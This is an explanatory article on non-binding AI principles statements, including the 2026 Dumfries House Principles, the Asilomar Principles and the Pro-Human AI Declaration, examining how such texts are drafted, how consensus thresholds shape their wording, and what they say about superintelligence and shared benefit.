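# Non-binding AI principles on superintelligence and shared benefit: how they are drafted, what they say and how they are received

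## What is a non-binding statement of AI principles?

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland in September. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the text, but it does not bind those companies.

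A principles statement is any published, non-binding text on how people should develop or use AI. It may be called a list, a declaration, a charter or an open letter. Researchers, companies, governments and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since 2017, mostly on topics like privacy, bias and transparency. A smaller number also cover how people can keep control of AI that far exceeds human ability, and who should get the wealth it produces.

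### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers class non-binding statements of AI principles as soft law, meaning norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as statutes, regulations and treaties in force. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define a soft-law program as one that creates substantial expectations that government does not directly enforce. Such expectations can still be enforced indirectly.

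A document's title does not settle whether it is hard or soft law. *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset of labelled references in international-law texts, instead tests whether states concluded the instrument as a binding agreement under international law. Some texts with "Declaration" in the title pass, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not, because the UN General Assembly adopted it only as a declaration, though parts of it may now reflect customary international law (rules that bind states because states treat them as binding). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found mandatory language in non-binding instruments too, so wording does not settle the question either. It also classed a "should" as enforceable soft law where the issuing body has enforcement powers, which makes the distinction between soft and hard law less clear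 than the two definitions suggest.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes binding from non-binding rules on three scales: obligation (whether the parties are bound), precision (how specifically the rule states what they must do) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, may interpret and apply it). A principles statement varies a good deal in precision, but it carries no legal obligation and almost never involves delegation. Its drafters can therefore agree quickly and with few resources, and can change the text when the technology changes, but the statement puts less pressure on the parties to comply.

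Non-state actors can also make soft law themselves. A foundation, a laboratory or a trade union cannot legislate, and a modern British king does not legislate on his own, but any of them can publish principles. Some of those involved at Dumfries House see the lack of legal force as a merit. Demis Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

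"Not legally binding" should not be read as "without effect". There are four main routes by which a text that nobody can enforce may still change what people do:

- Reputation: customers, staff and journalists can hold a company to words it has published.
- Shared expectations: once most developers describe good practice in the same terms, a firm that departs from it has some explaining to do.
- Procurement and contracts: a buyer can copy a principle into a purchase contract, and a court can enforce the contract.
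- Later legislation: a legislature can take over ideas that a non-binding text has already tried out.

The contractual route, the subject of The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022), is the easiest to overlook. It matters most where the buyer is a government with a large budget. The usual example of the legislative route is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019.

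Gutierrez and Marchant examined 634 AI soft-law programs from 2001 to 2019 for Brookings and found that only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Yet many countries have little else to rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that half of the jurisdictions it surveyed have no binding AI instrument of their own. EU law covers France and Germany, but Japan, Switzerland, Kenya and Chile have no binding law that covers general-purpose AI.

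### Five forms, and who speaks in each

The oldest form of statement covered here is the expert list, in which specialists speak in their own names, mainly to other researchers and developers and indirectly to governments. They know the subject but have no mandate from anyone. One example is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference held in California by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

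Governments issue non-binding AI principles as recommendations and declarations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) records that six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) had endorsed them by that June, when ministers of the G20 group of large economies agreed on a non-binding set derived from them. The G20 agreement brought in China and Russia, which are not OECD members. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a Recommendation adopted by 193 member states, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). Since 2023, a series of international AI summits has also produced declarations.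 All of these documents are addressed chiefly to governments, though the OECD's principles also address the organisations that build and run AI. Non-binding statements can still carry some obligations. UNESCO's member states have to report periodically on what they have done, as Pasqua points out, but they face no legal sanction if they have done little.

A company charter differs in that the company is writing about its own conduct. OpenAI's Charter of 2018, the best-known case, describes the company's mission and intentions to an audience that includes employees, investors, rivals and anyone wondering whether to trust it. A charter is usually broader than a voluntary commitment, which is a specific promise about its own conduct that a company has no legal duty to make. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) write that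 internal codes have a real influence on an organisation's culture. They also note that many organisations with their own principles have argued strongly for self-regulation.

Open letters are shorter and seek signatures. The Statement on Superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition. Its signatories speak as individuals to governments and the public, and the letter's influence depends almost entirely on who they are and how many have signed. The institute therefore verifies signatories by email, filters out duplicates and has a data team review the names.

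Coalition declarations come from organisations that usually agree on little else. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Its individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counts 33 principles under five themes. The coalition addresses lawmakers as much as companies, and in several principles it requests binding laws, including criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

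The Dumfries House Principles do not fit neatly into any of these categories. A king convened the meeting, a foundation ran the confidential talks that followed and published the result, and the companies contributed alongside academics, officials and charities. The audience is equally broad. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", without saying who "we" are. Such breadth is fairly normal. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 84 sets of guidelines by audience and found 27 that addressed several groups and 24 that addressed the issuer's own circle, such as its members or employees. Another 13 named no audience, which makes it hard to say who could breach them.

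### Superintelligence and shared benefit

Most early writing on AI ethics was about narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications. Daly and colleagues said in 2019 that they were discussing only narrow AI. The statements covered here concern more capable future systems, and they rely on a few terms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, which matters when a promise depends on the term. OpenAI's Charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

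Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each round speeds up the next. People worry that it could carry a developer from AGI to superintelligence faster than anyone can test the results. The term was once obscure enough to be confused with other uses of "self-improvement". *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared texts by keyword and found the word used in two senses. The Asilomar group urged great caution about machines that improve themselves, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wanted researchers to work more on improving themselves.

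Benefit sharing means spreading the gains from AI beyond those who build it. These gains may be access to AI systems, income, the capability to build the systems, or a say in how they are run. A promise to share one does not cover the others. The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration at the UN in September 2024 used a broader phrase, "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

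Statements of AI principles often address superintelligence and benefit sharing together. The first reason is that both concerns follow from the same property. A system's ability to do nearly all cognitive work better than people would make it both extremely valuable to its owner and very hard to overrule. If its developers lose control of it, there may be no benefits left to share. If they keep control, a handful of companies or governments could hold most of the world's productive capacity, which would make it urgent to decide who gets the proceeds.

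The Dumfries House principles contain both halves. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises all ten, including that AI is an essential engine of human progress, that caution at the frontier (where companies build the most capable models of the day) is common sense, and that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. The Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the text on "potential existential risks" (risks to humanity's survival or its future). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the same structure but a much angrier tone. Its preamble contrasts a "race to replace" humans with a path to "unprecedented health and prosperity", and its principles include both a conditional ban on developing superintelligence and a clause on shared prosperity.

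There is probably also a political reason to cover both danger and growth. People outside the AI laboratories would bear much of the risk, and a text that discussed only one of the two would attract fewer allies. A teachers' union and a computer scientist who fears extinction can sign the same declaration if it addresses both their concerns.

Most statements of AI principles still do not address superintelligence and shared benefit together. Most of the 27 sets of principles that Zeng and colleagues collected in 2018 did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, 73 included transparency and 41 included some general notion of doing good, but only six included solidarity.

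### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Participants at the Asilomar conference agree on the Asilomar AI Principles | Expert list |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | Company charter |
| May–June 2019 | OECD countries adopt their AI Principles; G20 ministers agree on a set derived from them | Intergovernmental |
| November 2021 | UNESCO member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Intergovernmental |
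| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months | Open letter |
| May 2023 | Scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign one sentence on the risk of extinction from AI | Open letter |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit | Intergovernmental |
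| May 2024 | The OECD updates its principles; companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks | Intergovernmental; voluntary commitments |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature; researchers sign the Manhattan Declaration | Treaty (hard law once in force); expert list |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence | Open letter |
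| March 2026 | A US-led coalition releases the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition declaration |
| December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles | Mixed |

### How many there are

Nobody has a full count of these statements. The most cited figure is still the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had a document of its own in the sample.

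Later teams collected more guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* held 167 at its last update in April 2020, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200. Corrêa explained in Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* that his team looked for texts from Asia, Latin America and Africa because earlier reviews had focused so heavily on North America and Europe. The largest collection so far is in *Governing AI in the World of Work*, an undated preprint that covers 245 documents.

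Each team chose its own rules for what to include, so these totals do not show growth over time. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several reviews, with samples ranging from 22 to 200 documents. The 634 programs in the Brookings database are a broader class that includes private standards and best practices as well as principles. About 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019. Keeping count has since become harder. AlgorithmWatch, which had no dedicated funding for its inventory and failed to crowdsource the work, stopped accepting new entries in April 2024.

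## Who drafts the statements, and how is the wording agreed?

The drafters of AI principles have to decide whom to invite and how much agreement a clause needs to be included. Both decisions affect the wording, and outsiders usually know little about either. The Asilomar AI Principles are a useful starting point because the organisers explained their method.

### The Asilomar process, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and technology executives, along with some economists, lawyers and philosophers, to a conference centre at Asilomar on the Californian coast. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe an invitation-only meeting that lasted two and a half days. The purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), was to find out what vision for AI the field shared, "should it exist".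 The drafting took six steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how people should manage the technology.
2. They reduced the list to a set of draft principles by looking for views that overlapped and for wording they could simplify.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the set heavily.
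4. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the drafts. They wrote several new principles, improved others, and in several cases came back with rival versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
6. The final list had 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

The 90% figure is a consensus threshold, meaning the share of participants who must approve a clause before it enters the text.

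The institute's account does not list the principles that failed, their vote shares or the number of candidates in the final survey. An outsider therefore can't tell how many principles the threshold removed, or whether the losing versions were stricter than the winning ones. The account also doesn't explain how the organisers chose when two versions of the same principle both passed. Some ideas probably dropped out long before the vote, since a search for overlap between earlier reports would tend to exclude a view found in only one of them.

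The institute published comments from people who signed, and a few come close to dissent. The Capability Caution principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts disagree about them. Two computer scientists who signed read it differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it on scientific grounds but added that "this principle bothers me". He took it to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he worried more about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and to prepare for that. An approval rate of 90% shows that people accepted the wording, but they may have understood it quite differently.

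The principle on value alignment (making an AI system's goals match human values) covers highly autonomous systems. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted it to cover systems that work alongside people as well. Some supporters of a clause may therefore have preferred a broader one.

### Why a high threshold favours loose wording

At a hypothetical conference of 100 participants, a breakout group has produced three versions of a clause on very advanced AI. Every participant votes yes or no on each version.

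| Invented wording | Approvals | At 90% | At 75% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should handle very advanced AI with great care. | 95 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Developers should test very advanced AI for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. | 84 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Developers should not train AI beyond an agreed level of ability until an outside body confirms that they can shut it down. | 61 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

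With a 90% threshold, only the sentence about great care makes the finished list. Readers would not learn from it that 84 people wanted mandatory testing or that 61 wanted outside inspection.

Approval falls because each added requirement gives someone a new reason to refuse. A participant may accept testing but object to publishing the results, or accept both but distrust outside bodies. Suppose 96% of participants would accept any single requirement, and different people object to different ones at random. A clause with two requirements then gets about 92% approval (0.96 × 0.96) and passes a 90% threshold, but a clause with three gets about 88% and fails. At a 75% threshold, the same group could agree on a clause with seven requirements.

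The threshold also determines how many people it takes to block a clause. Among 100 participants, that is 11 at a 90% threshold, 26 at 75% and 51 at 50%. If 11 of the participants work for AI companies and all of them oppose outside inspection, they can keep it out of a text that needs 90% approval, whatever the other 89 think.

However, very loose wording can lose the support of people who want a ban, because some of them vote against clauses they consider too weak. The effect also depends on who is voting. If the organisers of the invented conference had replaced 30 of the 39 opponents of outside inspection with supporters, the strictest version would have received 91 approvals and met the 90% threshold. Meeting a high threshold therefore shows broad agreement only among the people who were invited.

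Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because an expert list gets much of its authority from the claim that the field agrees. Organisers can't credibly make that claim about a clause that 39% of the participants rejected. Loose wording is also not always a fault. But organisers could keep a high threshold and still publish the approvals for every version, so that readers could see how much support the stricter ones had.

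### Confidential talks at Dumfries House

Other drafters have reached agreement without a survey. The table sets their methods beside Asilomar's.

| Statement | Who took part | Decision rule | Drafts or dissent made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Invited researchers, executives and other specialists | At least 90% in a survey | Comments from signatories, but no list of failed principles |
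| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Invited people from companies, government, civil society and universities | Not disclosed | The King mentioned disagreement, without details |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | An expert group, then member governments | Mutual agreement of the members | An account of the experts' deliberations, after adoption |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | An expert group, then member states | A majority is enough | A draft, open to public comment |
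| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Unions, faith groups, campaigners and researchers | Ratification at a meeting, voting rule not disclosed | None in the announcement |
| Statement on extinction risk, 2023 | The Center for AI Safety and the signatories | Each person signs or does not | The final sentence only |

Only the outline of the Dumfries House process is public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *King Charles to tell AI leaders* that the Ditchley Foundation, the King's Foundation, the King's Trust and the Sustainable Markets Initiative ran the September meeting. About 30 people from the industry were due to attend. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* found no published agenda or attendee list beforehand and no promise of a report afterwards.

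On the day, ABC News reported in *The king and AI* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan attended, and that someone from Anthropic was expected. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, adds representatives of civil society but does not name them.

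The King gave his own views in his opening speech, although a royal official had told Politico that he would only listen and encourage debate. He called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and argued for sufficient means of control before it is too late. He also asked the guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the technology. As convener, he therefore had some influence on the subject of the text before anyone began to draft it.

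The guests disagreed about at least one large question, whether to slow down, which the industry was then debating. Huang opposed a slowdown and told the meeting that individual companies should develop their AI safely and hold back products that are not safe enough. Three months later the text described prudence at the frontier as common sense. People who want a coordinated slowdown and people who think each company should judge for itself can both accept that phrase. Nobody has published the drafts, so nobody can show that the drafters chose the words for that reason. But if every large company could walk away from the talks, the text in practice needed nearly unanimous agreement, which favours loose wording even more than a 90% threshold does.

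After the meeting, the Ditchley Foundation developed the principles through "further confidential discussions". It lists six companies whose people took part, but does not say who represented them or what they changed. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), the King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement during the drafting, but nobody has said publicly who disagreed or about what.

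The status of the companies is also unclear. Thesis9 writes that they "have put their names to" the principles, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that the five-page document has no list of signatories. A company can contribute to a text without endorsing it. OpenAI came closer to endorsing the principles than most, because George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, said in the foundation's announcement that "we" welcome them. It is hard to establish what a company agreed to if it sent someone to the talks and then said nothing in public.

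The Next Web sets out the argument that confidentiality lets people speak more freely, but objects that outsiders can't tell whether such a private meeting is convening or lobbying. Candour is a good reason to withhold who said what, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of those who shaped the text, or the points on which they still disagree now that the text is public.

The King's involvement probably mattered more for attendance than for wording. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, said the gathering would not have been possible without the King. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Buckingham Palace has "a certain sort of cachet", and that Britain has a voice in the debate without being one of the two countries leading the world in AI.

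### Negotiation between states

Governments usually have specialists write the first draft. Jobin and colleagues report that national and international bodies set up expert committees to write policy documents, and they give the OECD's expert group on AI as an example. Diplomats and officials then negotiate over the experts' text.

The OECD makes recommendations by mutual agreement of its members. A country may abstain, but any country that objects can block the text, so the rule is stricter than Asilomar's. The OECD published an account of its expert group's deliberations later in 2019, after the members had adopted the principles.

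UNESCO's formal rule is less strict, because a majority of member states can adopt a recommendation. Its process was also more open. UNESCO appointed 24 experts in 2020 and published their draft for public comment before governments negotiated the final version in 2021. Readers can compare the two texts to see what changed, which they cannot do for Dumfries House.

The two organisations differ most in who gets to negotiate. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* points out that the OECD does not give low- and middle-income countries a forum for negotiation. The paper slightly overstates this by calling all OECD members high-income, since Mexico and Colombia are middle-income members. Non-members that endorsed the principles afterwards had no vote on the wording.

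K4D considers UNESCO the most influential international body in the field, partly because its members include nearly all of the world's poorer countries. But the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023, so it had no vote on the Recommendation. The 193 governments may well be the right group to agree rules on how a hospital or a police force uses AI, but they did not include the country that mattered most for controlling the most advanced systems.

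### Building a coalition across political camps

The organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration wrote it in several in-person workshops, then gathered in New Orleans to ratify it and finished the text afterwards. Hardin, who announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute in March 2026, does not say how ratification worked, who attended the workshops or whether any group withdrew because of the wording.

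The coalition's list has ten more principles than Asilomar's, and several are much more specific. Besides the criminal penalties for executives, they include a ban on legal personhood for AI and mandatory labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot. Such a long and specific list seems at first to contradict the argument about thresholds, since the endorsers range from the Progressive Democrats of America to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

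One of two likely explanations is that participants trade support for each other's clauses. A union that cares mainly about jobs can accept a family group's clause on children's attachment to chatbots, and the family group can accept the union's clause in return. Such bargains are much harder to make when participants vote on each principle separately, as they did at Asilomar.

The other explanation is that the coalition could agree more easily on measures such as criminal penalties for AI executives because it did not include the people those measures would burden. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* carries the logos of 42 organisations, none of which is a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models of its time).

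The coalition also has opinion polls on the principles. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed with the most popular one, that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% with the runner-up, a ban on exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI. Few political questions get such large majorities in the United States. But even the most popular principle would have missed Asilomar's 90% threshold, which suggests that people at an invitation-only conference are much more alike than the general public. The polls do not show that 83% of Americans would accept the whole declaration.

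### One sentence for many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, took the opposite approach and published a 22-word statement. The statement, which Blue and Hogan quote in full, says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern machine learning.

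The organisers chose the wording of the sentence without needing a meeting to approve it, and everyone else could sign or not. This is quick, and nobody can weaken the text by objecting. But the organisers still have to guess what people will accept, so they have the same reason to leave things out.

The drafters left out nearly everything that could cause an argument, including how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, and what anyone should do to prevent it. Blue and Hogan describe the statement as being about "rogue AI", but someone who thinks AI will stay under control and fears that terrorists will use it to design a pandemic could sign it just as easily.

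The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 made a more specific request: a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It collected over 30,000 signatures, according to Blue and Hogan, but not Altman's. It also drew a public rebuttal from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who said that its language exaggerated what AI could do and took attention away from the companies responsible. The shorter statement had far fewer signatories, but they included the heads of three leading laboratories.

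A signature campaign also hides disagreement that a vote would reveal. The attendees at Asilomar were a fixed group, so the 90% figure measured agreement within that group. Nobody has published how many people the Center for AI Safety approached, or how many of them declined. A long list of famous names shows that the view is respectable in the field, but not how common it is.

### The objection about legitimacy

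All of these methods depend on somebody's choice of participants, and Blue and Hogan think that this choice undermines the Asilomar principles. They draw a comparison with an earlier conference at Asilomar in 1975, where 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met with a handful of lawyers and journalists to discuss recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. A year later, the conference's recommendations became the basis of US government guidelines on research funding, so it matters who writes such texts.

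Twenty-five years later, many of the organisers met again with a broader group and concluded that the model no longer worked. Opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, and the scientists had commercial conflicts of interest. Paul Berg, the biochemist who had led the effort, wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan argue that AI was already at that point in 2017, because the people who organised and attended the conference had a financial stake in the technology.

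Blue and Hogan also list people who were not there, including Gebru, Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, all well known for criticising AI systems already in use. They argue that the resulting text dealt with distant dangers and neglected present harms. This is partly unfair, because the principles include clauses on personal privacy and on an arms race in autonomous weapons, which one signatory, Toby Walsh, described as already under way. Their criticism of the procedure is stronger. The institute surveyed only the people it had invited, so the critics had no chance to propose clauses or vote against them. Whittaker has since endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the same institute supports. This suggests that inviting different people can win the support of some critics.

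The complaint that companies help to write their own norms applies to many more statements than these. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, companies and alliances of companies issued 23, and a federation of trade unions issued one. Jobin and colleagues also found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups to propose audits to make AI more transparent, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Unlike a technical fix, which leaves the work with the company, an audit lets an outsider check it. This is only a correlation, and regulators may favour audits because auditing is what they do. Still, it is the most direct evidence that who writes a statement affects what it asks for.

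People from poorer countries have had even less of a say. In the collection by Jobin and colleagues, which had a gap in Africa and South America, India was the only country outside the high-income group with a document of its own. Later collections are broader, but the pattern recurred at Dumfries House. Five of the six companies that the Ditchley Foundation lists are American, and the sixth, Google DeepMind, is a London laboratory with an American owner. There is no sign that anyone from a poorer country helped to word the principle that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, although it concerns the whole world.

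Drafters usually reply that the people who build the systems have to be present. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute wrote that those with a part in developing AI have "a responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best". Osborne said much the same about responsibility in 2026. There is also the practical argument that developers know what is technically possible and are the ones who would have to change their behaviour.

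*AI safety summit a new era for global tech governance* (2023), from the British foreign-policy think tank BFPG, argues that technology companies have "the practical firepower" that governments lack, so Britain was right to give them a seat at the Bletchley summit rather than only consult them, as the EU, the UN and the US had done. BFPG also concedes that consensus is easier when the terms are broad, and that the summit's declaration gave little detail on how anyone would make frontier AI safe.

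The reply is a convincing argument for including developers. A group that writes rules for AI training without anyone who has trained a large model will probably make avoidable mistakes. But this does not justify letting the companies block a clause or excluding other people. Drafters could ask developers what is feasible, publish the developers' objections and leave the decision to a wider group. Even some contributors accept part of this. According to Thesis9, Hassabis said that the Dumfries House Principles begin to address questions that technologists cannot settle alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as if they alone decide what happens.

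Because the principles are non-binding, a developer could ignore a strict clause that a wider group adopted over its objection, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation. Drafters who want a frontier developer to follow their principles therefore have a reason to negotiate wording that it will accept, whatever the formal decision rule.

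## What do the statements say about superintelligence?

Most general lists of AI principles left out superintelligence when Zeng and colleagues compared them in 2018, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for the larger collections that came later. A new count would probably find that a higher share mention it, since several recent texts address only very advanced AI. The increase would not show that ordinary guidelines for hospitals or banks had changed.

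The statements that cover superintelligence differ widely in their recommendations. Some drafters only ask readers to keep an open mind about how capable AI may become. Others demand precautions in proportion to the expected harm, controls on self-improving systems, or a limit on whom superintelligence may serve. Since 2025, drafters have gone further and asked for the means to slow development, or for a prohibition until certain conditions are met.

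### The Asilomar clauses

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) end with five clauses on longer-term issues. Principle 19, the Capability Caution clause, cautions against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. It applies to what people believe and plan for, and does not require anyone to test or stop anything. It is still useful because a ministry that assumes AI will never run a research laboratory has no reason to plan for that possibility. However, the clause does not also caution against assuming that superintelligence is close.

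Under principle 20, advanced AI should receive care and resources in proportion to the change it could bring. Under principle 21, efforts to reduce catastrophic or existential risks must be in proportion to the "expected impact" of those risks, naturally read as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of human extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can't use principle 21 to justify doing nothing.

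Experts disagree about how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough range from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, who says that some experts put the chance at 2% to 20% and others above 90%. If destroying civilisation means everyone dies, the expected toll is 160 million deaths at 2% and 7.2 billion at 90%. Two people at those extremes can both sign principle 21 and still disagree about how much safety work is enough.

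Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. This duty depends on what a system is designed to do, so it applies without anyone first estimating the probability of disaster. However, the word "designed" now makes the principle's scope unclear. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Claude is a general-purpose model that Anthropic also sells to businesses, yet it helps to build its own successors. A strict reader could conclude that Claude was not designed to self-improve and that principle 22 therefore does not apply to it, though the drafters would probably have wanted it to.

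Under the last clause, principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. This restriction would matter even if the system were perfectly safe, because a dictator could still use an obedient superintelligence. On its own, though, the clause allows anyone with good intentions to build a system they can't control. A company can also meet it on paper by writing the benefit of humanity into its mission statement, as OpenAI has done.

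### Research and planning in Beijing

Chinese researchers took up the subject two years after Asilomar. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had also led the 2018 comparison, was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released them in May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University, an industry alliance and others endorsed them the same day.

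The clause on long-term planning encourages continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. It also suggests "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. Under other clauses, researchers should keep making AI systems more controllable, and everyone should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

Unlike a control clause, a research clause treats ignorance as the main problem. It has no trigger, so the duty starts at once but never gets stricter as AI becomes more capable. A laboratory could fund a good deal of research on superintelligence risk while racing to build superintelligence. Even so, TechNode (2019) found more substance in the Beijing text than in the OECD's, which it called bland, partly because the Chinese drafters acknowledged AGI and superintelligence at all. Their clause is also evidence that Western researchers are not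 the only ones who worry about such systems.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a rarer promise, to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

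A competitor's progress triggers this clause, not danger in OpenAI's own systems. If the clause worked, one fewer company would be racing, and the leader could take more time over safety. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also has no effect while OpenAI is ahead, and the next passage of the Charter gives it a reason to stay ahead by saying that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective.

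The promise seems to be dormant. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) found no mention in them of stepping aside for anyone. OpenAI instead notes that it has become a much larger force in the world and pledges to be open about when and how the principles may change. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by five core principles, beginning with "democratization". Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had already dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but the promise is unreliable.

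### Catastrophic harm in the summit declarations

Governments began with a strong warning in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China signed. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. The signatories said that companies developing frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They themselves promised mainly to identify shared risks and cooperate on policy.

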